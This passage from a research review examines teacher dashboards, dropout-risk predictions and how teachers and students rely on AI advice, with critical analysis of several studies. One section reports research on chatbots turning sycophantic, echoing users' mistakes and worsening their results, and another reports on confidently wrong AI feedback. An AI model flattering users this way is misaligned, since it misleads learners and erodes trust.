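Some of the figures were inaccurate. According to AlZoubi and Baran, most instructors still found the charts useful, and the discrepancies led them to check the data against their own observations or students' comments. One instructor did not use the dashboard at all, saying, "I couldn't see the value of reflecting on something that I know is incorrect." Others could still compare sessions to track their progress. Such comparisons work only if the errors stay roughly constant. A rising line still means more raised hands if the cameras miss a third of them every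 week. But if the cameras miss more hands when students sit in groups, a lesson with more group work could look like one with less participation.

The evidence for reflection comes mainly from what instructors told the researchers. The dashboard included reflection questions, but only three instructors completed them. Most found them time-consuming and redundant because they were already discussing their data in the interviews, so it is hard to know how much they would have reflected without an interviewer. The categories are not very reliable either, because AlZoubi and Baran's codebook uses the same remark, about always starting with questions, as the example for three different codes.

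One instructor became more conscious of using active learning strategies, "knowing that I can detect them through the system". This could help students, but it also gives instructors a reason to favour activities the cameras can count. For example, asking for a show of hands every five minutes would improve the chart more reliably than giving students a difficult problem to think about in silence.

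Before they used the dashboard in AlZoubi and Baran's study, instructors with more than five years' experience mostly hoped to discover something new about their teaching, while less experienced ones wanted to know whether they were teaching properly. Research by van Leeuwen and colleagues, cited in *Conceptualizing Teacher Recipience of Analytics Dashboards* (Koh, Jonathan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that age and years of experience explain little of the variation in how teachers use dashboards. Teachers' beliefs about teaching, their knowledge of their students and their ability to read charts seem to matter more. The two findings could both be right, since the first is about what 15 people hoped for and the second is about how teachers use dashboards.

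### When prior knowledge helps, and when it misleads

Designers have to decide how much interpretation to leave to the teacher. *The TA Framework* (2020), a guide to designing tools that support teachers during lessons, describes this as a tension. A system that shows plain figures lets teachers apply what they know about individual students and about events in class that the system missed, but teachers sometimes find such figures too low-level to be useful. A system that labels a student "struggling" saves the teacher work, but the label may not account for circumstances such as a family move that made the student miss a week of homework.

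Students also value this knowledge. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of views on AI in school classrooms, students thought that teachers had a "better connection" with them and would understand what they really needed. Many teachers, however, worried that students might find an AI's decisions fairer and more reliable, because teachers may have intentions that students dislike. This worry has some basis, since a teacher who knows a student well may also have made up their mind about that student long ago.

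Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes and to question information that does not. *Confirmation bias and trust* (Nazaretsky et al., 2021) examines its role in schools through the views of science teachers who had tried several kinds of AI-based technology. The teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected the technology to be absolutely correct, even when grading open-ended questions, where there may be no absolute truth. Together, these attitudes would make it hard for an output to change a teacher's mind, because teachers would treat both mistakes and unexpected results as reasons to distrust the system.

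These are initial findings about attitudes, and reluctance alone does not establish bias. The teachers may have been right about their students and shown good judgement in resisting the recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation is under-reliance only if the recommendation was correct. Whether a teacher is biased depends on how much the output changes their belief compared with how much it should.

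Suppose a teacher has watched a pupil work for months and is 90% sure that she understands fractions. A system flags her as not understanding them. It flags 80% of pupils who don't understand fractions, but also 20% of those who do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she does not understand is now

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The teacher should still think the pupil probably understands fractions, so it would be reasonable not to put her in a remedial group. But the chance that she doesn't has risen from 10% to 31%, which justifies giving her a couple of problems to check. A biased teacher would ignore the flag and stay at 10%, while a teacher who put her in the remedial group because of the flag alone would be giving it too much weight.

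The calculation depends on the teacher's 90% being well founded. If the teacher based it on the pupil nodding in class, they should start from a lower figure and give the flag more weight. Teachers also rarely know how often a system flags pupils wrongly, so they have to guess how far to trust it.

Teachers can also be misled when an output agrees with their impressions. In *ClassMind* (2025), six teachers tried a system that analyses classroom recordings and gives feedback on lessons. They trusted it more when its outputs matched what they had noticed themselves. Such matches are some reason to trust a system, but they add little to what the teacher already thinks, and the teacher and the system can both be wrong. A teacher who thinks a quiet pupil is uninterested may take a low count of spoken contributions as confirmation, even though the pupil is quiet because she is shy. Teachers can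 often learn most from outputs that don't match their impressions, but a teacher who trusts a system because it agrees with them may be least willing to believe those outputs.

Teachers need to see what an output is based on to check it against what they know. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, six instructors tried a dashboard that summarized students' conversations with a chatbot but didn't show the students' exact prompts or the chatbot's full answers. All six agreed that the dashboard was trustworthy, but instructors also noted that it was harder to judge how the system had reached its conclusions without seeing the conversations. An instructor who reads that a student "relies heavily on hints" but can't see any of the hints can do little more than judge whether the description sounds like that student. One instructor suggested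 making details available for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students choose how much to show.

In the follow-up article *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) recommend that teachers be able to review, change and if necessary override recommendations before students receive them. A teacher could then correct an output that ignores an orchestra trip, but could also delete a correct recommendation because it was unwelcome. A record of overrides alone would not distinguish the two cases.

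Teachers can catch such bias more easily if they decide in advance what would count against an explanation. Before opening the individual scores for week 6, Ruth could write down that if the topic was too hard for everyone, the average for the 16 pupils who stayed at school should also have dropped well below 7.5. If their average is 7.4, she has good reason to abandon her explanation before she spends another lesson on it.

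## What do teachers do after reading a display, and whom does it help?

After interpreting a display, teachers may speak to a pupil, reteach something, refer a student to another service or do nothing. A response that supports the learner's own management of their study is co-regulation. Two teachers who see the same red mark can leave very different amounts of this management to the pupil. One tells her that she forgot to carry the ten in question 4 and should redo it. The other asks how she could check her answer, which points to a problem but leaves her to find the cause and choose the remedy, as the first teacher has already done for her.

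A beginner may need the more direct kind of help from a teacher, as with hints from software. That help starts to replace the pupil's self-regulation when the teacher keeps noticing and deciding things that the pupil could now notice and decide herself.

### Feedback after a glance at the dashboard

Some of the most detailed classroom evidence comes from Dutch primary schools that use Snappet, practice software for tablets. While pupils work, the teacher's screen shows a row of coloured marks for each pupil, including green for right answers and red for wrong ones. *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices* (Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar, 2020) builds on a study of these classrooms that the same two researchers published in 2017.

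In the 2017 study, observers watched 38 maths lessons, each with a different teacher, and noted what the teacher did after each look at the dashboard. Teachers looked an average of 8.3 times per 50-minute lesson, with a range of 2 to 22. More than two thirds of the looks came while pupils were practising on their own. Of the 317 looks, 118 led to feedback, 90 to extra instruction, and 27 to a change in materials or pace. The other 82 led to no visible action. The researchers suggest that teachers also used the dashboard to confirm what they already thought, so these looks may still have been useful.

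When teachers helped pupils without looking at the dashboard first, they mostly helped those of low ability (the lowest-scoring quarter on a national maths test). After looking at it, they gave more of their help to pupils of middle and high ability. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

The software may partly explain this shift. In its adaptive mode, Snappet picks problems that each pupil has about a 75% chance of answering correctly. A strong pupil on hard problems will then get about as many red marks as a weak pupil on easy ones, and a teacher who responds to red marks will help both. Teachers may also have helped the weakest pupils before they looked at the dashboard. The study compared how teachers distributed two kinds of help within the same lessons, so it does not show that low-ability pupils received less help overall than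 they would have without a dashboard.

Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar (2021), in *The equalizing effect of teacher dashboards on feedback in K-12 classrooms*, also examined what kind of feedback pupils received. Task feedback is about the answer. Process feedback addresses how the pupil is working, for example by reminding them to read the explanation first. Personal feedback is a general comment such as "You are doing great!" Metacognitive feedback helps pupils monitor and control their learning, for example by asking how they could check an answer.

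The study covered 372 remarks to individual pupils in 35 lessons. When teachers had not looked at the dashboard, 94% of the task and process feedback they gave low-ability pupils was about the task, compared with 75% for high-ability pupils. After looking, they gave all ability groups a similar mix. The "equalizing" in the title therefore refers to the kind of feedback. The amount of feedback each ability group received did not differ significantly according to whether teachers had looked, so the study does not confirm the shift reported in 2017. The two studies' samples may also overlap, since each drew on eight primary schools and teachers who averaged 19 years' experience.

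The 2020 study recorded far more feedback, 3,410 remarks in 65 lessons, and its results look different. The table compares the feedback teachers gave after looking at the dashboard with all their other feedback.

| Kind of feedback | 35 lessons, after a look | 35 lessons, other | 65 lessons, after a look | 65 lessons, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 44% | 85% | 36% | 30% |
| Process | 48% | 12% | 28% | 31% |
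| Personal | 8% | 3% | 28% | 28% |
| Metacognitive | 0% | 0% | 7% | 6% |

In the 35 lessons, process feedback was four times as common after teachers looked at the dashboard, but in the 65 lessons it was slightly less common. The study of 35 lessons counted only remarks to particular pupils, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the claim that dashboards lead teachers to give more process feedback looks weakly supported.

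Metacognitive feedback does the most to return regulation of learning to pupils, but teachers rarely gave it, with or without the dashboard. The display may be part of the reason, because teachers can see on it which answers are wrong but can only guess from those errors whether pupils are checking their own work.

Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar also compared lessons in which teachers gave their dashboard feedback in blocks with lessons in which they mixed it with other feedback. They take mixing as a sign that the dashboard has become part of a teacher's routine. They conclude that it goes with more effective feedback, but their figures do not quite support this. Process and metacognitive feedback, which they describe as the most effective kinds, made up 42% of dashboard feedback in the blocked lessons but only 32% in the mixed ones. Metacognitive feedback alone made up 17% in the blocked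 lessons and 4% in the mixed ones. However, the blocked lessons contained only 18 metacognitive remarks, so one or two teachers could have made most of them.

### Who gets help again?

In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) followed help from one class session to the next among 339 students in 14 US maths classes during the 2022–23 school year. The students practised with MATHia, an intelligent tutoring system that gives step-by-step problems and feedback. Teachers watched progress on a dashboard and could press "Mark as Helped" after helping a student. Jin and colleagues matched the records of these presses with 1.4 million student actions.

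Jin and colleagues also interviewed nine maths teachers, who said they tried to share their attention fairly. One suggested that students who had already received help twice should probably get individual help after class. In the classroom records, however, students whom the teacher had not helped before received help in 2.6% of their sessions, compared with 6.8% for students whom the teacher had helped before. The link between earlier and later help was weaker but remained after the researchers accounted for idle time, class size and other differences between students and classes.

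The table shows how events in one session were related to events in the next.

| In one session | In the next session |
|---|---|
| The teacher helped the student | The teacher was more likely to help again |
| The student was idle for two minutes or more | The teacher was less likely to help |
| The student acquired new skills | The teacher was less likely to help |
| The teacher helped the student | No clear change in idling |
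| The teacher helped the student | No clear change in new skills |

Idle students were more likely to get help in the same session, so teachers responded to idleness. But teachers did not follow it up in the next session, although they tended to follow up with students they had already helped.

Repeated help may be fair if some students need more of it, but it could also go to students who ask more often or sit where the teacher usually stands. If co-regulation works well, students should need less of it over time, yet the share of sessions with help rose to about 10% among students with three earlier visits. These students may have come to depend on the teacher, or they may have had lasting difficulties that the teacher was right to follow up. The records do not show what teachers said, so it is unclear whether they gave students the answer or asked them to explain a step.

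Help and learning were weakly related within a session (a correlation of about 0.13), but help did not predict learning in the next. Jin and colleagues suggest that help may often solve an immediate problem without changing how the student works, and that the next session may cover different material. Their measure of learning could also have hidden a benefit. They estimated the probability of a correct answer, P, with the formula

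log(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β + γn

where θ is the student's general level, β is how easy the skill is, γ is the learning rate and n is the number of earlier attempts at the skill. A student counted as having acquired a skill when P first passed 80%.

This formula counts right and wrong answers together, unlike Performance Factors Analysis. If a teacher's explanation helped a student answer the next five questions correctly, n would rise by five, just as it would if she got all five wrong. Her answers do affect the estimate of θ, but θ is a single figure for all her sessions. Learning is also very slow in this model. With the estimated γ of 0.0092, a student would need about 59 more attempts to go from 70% to 80%.

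Finding no long-term benefit is therefore weak evidence that the help did not last. The benefit within a session is doubtful for the same reason, since students who practise more pass more thresholds and may also have more chances to get help.

The help records have gaps too. Teachers marked help in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions, although Jin and colleagues had chosen classes whose teachers used the button for marking help relatively often. If a teacher remembers to press it mainly for a few students she is watching, her help will look more concentrated on those students than it was.

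### Does a better display lead to better help?

Trials that give some teachers a display and withhold it from others can provide stronger evidence of a benefit. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested Lumilo this way, a pair of mixed-reality glasses that show a teacher live data about pupils using a tutoring system. According to Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar, teachers spent more time with pupils who were working unproductively, and this improved those pupils' learning.

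As Jin and colleagues describe it, Lumilo distinguishes several reasons why a pupil may need attention. "Idle" means no activity for at least two minutes. "Struggle" means that a pupil has tried to master a skill three or more times without success. "Misuse" covers rapid guessing and abuse of hints. A row of red marks could come from a pupil who is struggling and may need an explanation, or from one who is clicking through hints and may already understand the topic but need to talk about how they are working.

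The trial supports giving teachers this information during a lesson. It doesn't show which of their responses helped, because teachers chose how to act on the information. A gain in learning also doesn't show that pupils got better at noticing when they were stuck. If a teacher reliably arrives after two minutes of inactivity, pupils could even have less need to ask for help.

*Following the Impact Chain of the LA Cockpit* (Karademir, Borgards and colleagues, 2024) tested a dashboard with 16 secondary school teachers and 403 students. Students in classes with the dashboard gained more knowledge from pre-test to post-test than those in classes without it. Their teachers sent 355 feedback messages, mostly about how students were working. However, this was a quasi-experiment, so the classes may have differed in other ways. The dashboard both showed teachers who was in difficulty and gave them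 a new, easy way to write to those students, and the comparison cannot separate the benefits of the two.

After helping students, teachers can check whether the help worked by giving them a new question to solve alone. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* describes a Year 10 lesson on Boolean logic, the rules for combining true and false statements. Several students thought that "A and not B" was false when A is true and B is false. The teacher explained it with a truth table, then asked about "X or not Y" with both X and Y false. Most students reportedly applied the operators correctly. But the right answer to both questions was "true", so a student could have got the second one right just by remembering that "false" had been wrong the first time. Adding another new question whose answer was "false" would have made this a better test.

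The guide also found that a quiz report could give teachers a bad reason to act. In a constructed test, its software labelled three learners as missing a question that nobody had given them. A teacher who trusted the report might have chased them for an answer.

### Risk predictions at the Open University

At the Open University in the UK, part-time tutors each support about 15 to 20 distance learners, most of whom they rarely see. Each week, a system called OU Analyse predicts which students will not submit their next assignment. It combines four models fitted to the previous year's students, and predicts that a student will not submit if at least three of the models predict this. Tutors see a red, amber or green label for each student and decide for themselves what to do.

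In a study of 59 tutors, seven never opened the dashboard, and half opened it in no more than about 13% of the weeks, or roughly five weeks of a 40-week course. Attendance at the optional briefings was only 5–6%. Among tutors who used the predictions, some emailed or phoned students at risk, some referred them to the student support team, and some did nothing because they already knew why a student was offline. One tutor said the predictions generally confirmed her suspicions but also alerted her to two students she had not been worried about.

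Other tutors were less enthusiastic. Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, interviewed 30 tutors in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The tutors found descriptive data, such as students' activity and marks, more useful than the predictions shown beside them, and did not think the dashboard had contributed much to how they supported students. In an earlier study of 240 teachers at the university, most could use the displays fairly easily, but many struggled to turn them into concrete help (Rienties, Herodotou and colleagues, 2018, *Making Sense of Learning Analytics Dashboards*).

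A tutor cannot tell from a red label why a student might miss the deadline. The student may be ill, may not understand the assignment or may have planned badly. The tutor can find out by asking, and can then help the student plan the remaining work. A reminder may get this assignment in on time but leave the next one just as likely to be late.

SoLAR's *Predictive learning analytics* tells the story of Emma, an engineering student whose tutor acted on a prediction and helped her get an extension. She finished the course with 80%. An extension can be what a student needs, but it helps with one deadline and may not improve her planning. The story also cannot show what would have happened without the prediction.

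Larger studies found better results among students whose tutors used the system. Whitelock (2024) reports that about 7–8% more students pass where tutors use it regularly, and that retention of ethnic minority students rises by about 10% with its use. In the study of 59 tutors and 1,325 students, the tutor's use of the system and the student's best previous score were the best predictors of passing and completing a course.

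In that study, the odds of completing were 7.4 times as high for each one-unit increase in use. The published analysis treats one unit as an extra 10% of weeks, but the measure appears to run from 0 (never) to 1 (every week). If so, an extra 10% of weeks would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

Self-selection could explain even this smaller difference. The tutors had volunteered, and those who opened the dashboard most may also have answered emails faster and checked the forums more often. Low use could also be partly a result of students leaving, because a tutor whose students have mostly withdrawn by spring has little reason to keep checking for predictions.

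Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues (2019), in *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics*, studied 559 tutors and more than 14,000 students. They made a better comparison by comparing students with those the same tutors had taught a year earlier without predictions. The clearest improvement was among students whose tutors were "average" users, who opened the system in 10% to 40% of weeks and contacted students at risk.

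Comparing tutors with themselves across the two years controls for the simplest form of self-selection, which comes from stable traits such as conscientiousness, but not for changes between the years. A tutor with a lighter workload in the second year might have used the dashboard more and also had more time for students. The course could have changed too, which researchers could check by looking at tutors who had no access in either year.

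Students whose tutors made average use of the system benefited most, which is also odd because Whitelock reports that retention rises the more tutors use it. Heavy users may have had more students in difficulty, or frequent checking may add little once a tutor has contacted everyone at risk. The predictions probably helped some tutors reach students they would have missed, but these studies do not show how much of the improvement the predictions caused. Giving access to randomly chosen tutors would provide a much clearer answer.

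In an evaluation, the Open University interviewed nine module teams that had hoped the dashboard would improve retention or pass rates, and none thought it had. But a team could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points, because results vary from year to year.

### Conversations with AI: what teachers want to see and what students want to keep private

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* describes a prototype dashboard that uses a second AI to analyse each student's chatbot conversation after it ends. It sorts the student's prompts into planning, monitoring and improving a solution, then writes a short summary for the instructor. It also lists possible risks, such as the student asking directly for answers or failing to check them. Six instructors and eight students tried the prototype with data from 230 conversations in a programming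 course.

The instructors liked quickly seeing what a student had been trying to do. They also wanted to rank students on different measures, see the most common topics and mistakes in the class, and follow how students' use of AI changed over time. Some of this would help them teach the whole class. For example, if many students ask the chatbot why their loop never stops, the instructor can explain loops in the next lecture without knowing who asked.

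The students were willing to share a general summary, the concepts they found difficult and how they had reasoned towards a solution. They were less willing to share details. One did not want instructors to see the exact conversation or the number of questions, in case it seemed like too many. Another wanted to keep immature ideas and wrong hypotheses private. A third warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism in grading could set students against teachers and discourage students from using AI tools.

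The prototype already crosses one of these boundaries. It hides the conversations but shows the number of recorded sessions beside each student's name and the number of messages in each session. An instructor might read a high count as a sign of dependence when the student was in fact asking careful follow-up questions. If students start to ask fewer questions to avoid that impression, the display will have discouraged them from seeking help when they are stuck, which self-regulated learners need to do.

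Students also thought the summaries could help their own learning. One said that they often did not know what they were lacking when they asked AI for help, and that a summary could point it out. This suggests showing the summary to the student first, asking what they still find difficult, and letting them add a comment before the instructor sees it. The student could then evaluate the conversation before the instructor did, and the instructor would learn whether the student had noticed the problem themselves.

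The students reacted favourably, rating their comfort with what the dashboard shared at 4.25 out of 5 on average. But they were judging a prototype in a workshop, with pseudonyms. They might feel less comfortable if the summary described their own recent conversation and the person reading it was about to mark their assignment.

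## Do users know when the model may be wrong?

How much a tutor should trust a red label, or a student should trust a chatbot's advice, depends on how often it is wrong and in what way. Some errors come from the data, because clicks are a poor measure of studying and logs miss work on paper. Even with good data, a predictive model raises false alarms and misses some students who need help. It also estimates probabilities, which a label doesn't show. If "high risk" starts at 50%, students at 51% and 97% get the same label, while a student at 49% gets a different one. The model may also raise more false alarms for some groups of students than for others. A tutor who knows that models make mistakes may still not know these details about the system they use.

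### When most flags are false

Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 first-year students will fail. A model flags 70 of them. It also flags 10% of the 900 students who will pass.

| | Will fail | Will pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |

Of the 160 flags, 90 are false, because 900 of the 1,000 students pass and the model wrongly flags one in ten of them. A tutor who knows only the one-in-ten rate could easily expect far fewer false flags. Overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, can also mislead. A vendor could truthfully advertise 88% accuracy, since the model is right about 880 students, but a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 900.

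The flags are still useful. A flagged student has a 44% chance of failing, compared with less than 4% for a student without a flag. A tutor who phoned all 160 flagged students would reach 70 of the 100 who need help, while 160 calls to random students would reach about 16. The other 90 flagged students would pass anyway. Calling them does little harm if the tutor asks how the course is going, but more if the tutor tells them they are likely to fail.

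A flag can also be more reliable for some students than for others. Suppose half of the 1,000 students entered through an access programme, and 80 of them will fail, compared with 20 of the other 500. The model finds 70% of failing students and wrongly flags 10% of passing students in both groups. In the access group, 42 of the 98 flags are false (43%), compared with 48 of the 62 in the other group (77%). A designer could make the flags equally reliable only by letting the model miss a larger share of failing students, or wrongly flag a larger share of passing students, in one group than in the other.

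### Wisconsin's early warning system

The US state of Wisconsin used a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It gave schools a dropout risk score for every middle-school pupil, calculated from more than 40 pieces of information. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with almost a decade of data. Nearly 97% of the pupils in the low-risk group finished high school on time, as did 70% of those in the high-risk group.

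High-risk pupils were therefore about three times as likely as the average pupil in the state not to graduate on time (30% against roughly 10%). But a counsellor who assumed that pupils with this label would not graduate on time would have been wrong about most of them. Some may have graduated because their school helped them. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Even at 12%, most of these pupils would have graduated on time without the label. The state did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response, so nobody can tell from the records which pupils graduated because of a school's help and which would have graduated anyway.

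The predictions were more accurate for non-White pupils than for White pupils, which contradicts several earlier studies of prediction in social settings. Perdomo and colleagues warn that this difference could still lead the system to put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally at risk. They also found that a pupil's school and district predicted graduation almost as well as the full set of data. Within a school, test scores and other individual characteristics were only weakly related to who graduated. A high score therefore probably reflects mostly the pupil's school, even if a counsellor takes it as a sign of the pupil's effort.

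### Errors in generated feedback

Chatbots usually present right and wrong answers in the same confident style. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and sorted the errors by their likely effect on students. Some errors are easy to spot, such as feedback that included birds and fish on a question about dog and cat owners. Others are wrong explanations in convincing language, which students may learn as if they were correct. According to the paper, these convincing errors are likely to do more lasting harm. It also suggests that noticing an error could even strengthen students' learning, because they have to go back over the question.

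A chatbot's errors can also start with the user. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied people who discussed a ranking task with a chatbot over several turns. When users' mistakes carried over into the chatbot's responses, its feedback got worse and so did the users' final results. A student who asks a chatbot to check an answer may therefore see their own mistake repeated and take it as independent confirmation.

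### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can count over-reliance (following a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one) only if they know the right answer, so they mostly use tasks with answers fixed in advance. The terms fit predictions less well. If a tutor phones a flagged student who later passes, the tutor has acted on a false alarm, but the call was still sensible if the student had a 44% chance of failing.

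Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online who were not tutors. Participants judged whether tutors' remarks to students were effective praise, which is specific and credits effort, unlike a plain "good job". Each person judged 20 remarks without AI and 20 with each of four displays of AI advice. The advice came from an older version of GPT-4, and the researchers set it to be right for 16 of every 20 remarks. Newer models would probably make fewer and different mistakes, so the results mainly concern how people respond to advice that is right 80% of the time.

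In the published averages, non-tutors followed wrong advice more often than tutors (74% vs. 66%) and overrode correct advice less often (13% vs. about 20%). These averages include the round without AI, when there was no advice to follow or override. The table shows that round separately from the average of the four rounds with advice.

| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, with AI |
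|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks the AI got wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Remarks the AI got right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |

Without advice, both groups already misjudged more than half of the remarks that the AI got wrong. These remarks were probably difficult or debatable for anyone. Even the two experienced tutors who first labelled the remarks sometimes disagreed, and a learning scientist settled those cases. A participant who made the same mistake as the AI may therefore have made it independently. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors. These effects are large, but much smaller than the raw rates of 70% and 80% suggest.

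Non-tutors still did slightly better overall, because most of the advice was good. In 20 remarks with AI, the average tutor made 5.7 errors, rejecting about 2.9 correct suggestions and accepting 2.8 wrong ones. The average non-tutor made 4.9 errors, rejecting 1.7 correct suggestions and accepting 3.2 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading the remarks would have made only four errors, fewer than either group, despite an over-reliance rate of 100%. A low over-reliance rate is therefore not by itself a sign of good judgement.

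The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show that expertise made the tutors override the AI's advice. The researchers describe the tutors as experts whose scepticism or confidence reduced their accuracy, but without AI the tutors judged 70% of the remarks correctly, compared with 71% for the non-tutors. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. Teachers sometimes resist an output because they know the student, but these tutors were judging strangers' remarks. The researchers also made sure that the first five suggestions were right so that people would not lose confidence in the AI, which may have made both groups more willing to follow it later. Written explanations in some of the displays affected reliance too.

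### Students with chatbots

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. Students accepted 52% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28.5% of the right ones.

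Students who rejected a wrong solution were only slightly better than chance at finding the right one. They picked it from the four other answers 22 times out of 69 (32%), when guessing would have given 25%.

Subject knowledge may help more than knowledge of AI. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems with chatbot suggestions, six of which were deliberately wrong. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher were better at accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones (r = 0.37). Self-rated knowledge of AI was not significantly related to either following bad suggestions or rejecting good ones, perhaps because knowing that chatbots make mistakes does not help a student see that a particular loop stops one step too early. The evidence isn't clear-cut, though, because programming knowledge was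 significantly associated with rejecting fewer good suggestions but not with following fewer bad ones.

Both experiments gave students advice they had not asked for. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed 315 conversations from autumn 2023 in which 182 university students asked ChatGPT their own questions during quizzes in science, economics and other subjects. Students followed 30 of the 56 wrong answers (54%) and 133 of the 259 correct ones (51%). On these figures, they did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But some of the correct answers did not address the question, as when ChatGPT explained that it could not draw a graph, and students could hardly follow those. Excluding these, students followed 62% of the correct answers, which is still not reliably more than the 54% of wrong answers they followed.

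The students were about as likely to ignore good advice from ChatGPT and then answer wrongly (22% of its good, relevant answers) as to follow wrong advice and answer wrongly (23% of its wrong answers). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI, pointing out that the first outcome was more common (46 conversations) than the second (13). However, ChatGPT gave far more good answers than wrong ones, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice.

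Students who followed a correct and relevant answer still got the quiz question wrong about half the time. In one example, ChatGPT gave the correct formula for a change in entropy, heat divided by temperature, but the student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they used degrees Celsius instead of kelvins. The paper lists this among the cases in which the student followed the advice, but its explanation says the student did not. "Following" is hard to define when a student takes a formula from a chatbot and does the rest alone. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers checked its labels against fewer than 30 conversations labelled by people, so small differences in the counts mean little.

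### Trust is not the same as reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and people can rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), eight graduate students in computer science described trusting teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but using AI more. They worried about seeming incompetent or bothering people. AI was also available at two in the morning, and one student liked being able to check things "privately without anyone judging me".

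Using AI despite distrusting it is not necessarily a mistake, since a student can use it every day and check whatever it produces. Pal and colleagues recorded how much students said they used AI, but not how often they accepted wrong answers from it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that at least a few students use AI even though they distrust it, but they don't show that these students over-relied on it. They also suggest that making a chatbot seem less trustworthy might not reduce its use much, since the students already doubted it and valued it for other reasons.

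In the Python experiment, by contrast, students who had followed more of the wrong suggestions reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (r = 0.44), but their trust in AI before the task was not significantly related to this over-reliance. Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which trust makes students accept suggestions and each accepted suggestion increases their trust. But the trust may have been mostly a result of the over-reliance, since students who don't notice an error have no reason to think badly of the chatbot. A correlation with trust measured afterwards cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

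Pressure can also make people rely on outputs that they doubt. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software engineering students in Canada who used AI in a semester-long team project. Some already knew that the AI could be wrong and accepted the risk anyway. Students described letting it make design decisions and then write code, until they were stuck with a program that they had created but could not understand, and needed the AI even more. They said that deadlines, unfamiliar technology and an expectation that they would use AI all pushed them to rely on it.

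These are students' own accounts, so they cannot show how many wrong outputs anyone accepted. But Cassee and colleagues report that this loss of judgement showed up only in focus groups and in answers that students wrote in their own words, not in the multiple-choice survey questions.

### What people know about a model's limits

People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor measure of what they know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan to rate their AI literacy and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. Correlations between the ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which weakens correlations, but correcting for this would raise the highest one only to about a third. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low, while another 59 rated themselves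 low despite near-average scores. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites similar findings from other fields and argues that schools need objective tests to judge whether training works.

Even a good test of this kind covers only general knowledge of AI. One question in the Taiwanese test is which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. A teacher could get full marks without knowing how many of the red labels on their own dashboard are false.

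Zhang and colleagues tested what teachers knew but did not observe whether they followed wrong outputs. The studies of tutors' praise, maths puzzles and Python problems observed whether people followed wrong outputs but did not test what they knew about the AI's limits. Even together, these studies cannot show whether people who understand a model's limits rely on it more sensibly, although much AI training assumes that they do.

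### Does training change what people do?

The Estonian puzzle study was also a randomised test of training. Nineteen of the 36 students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether the training helped. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 27 percentage points fewer acceptances to 13 more.

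The text did have one clear but unwanted effect. Students who read it rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the other group. The text may have made them more suspicious in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because general suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. But their data don't rule out a reduction as large as the increase in rejected correct solutions, so general suspicion remains a possible explanation.

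A general warning does not identify which outputs to distrust, and an experiment outside education also suggests that such warnings may not help. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that its researchers Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Encouraging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

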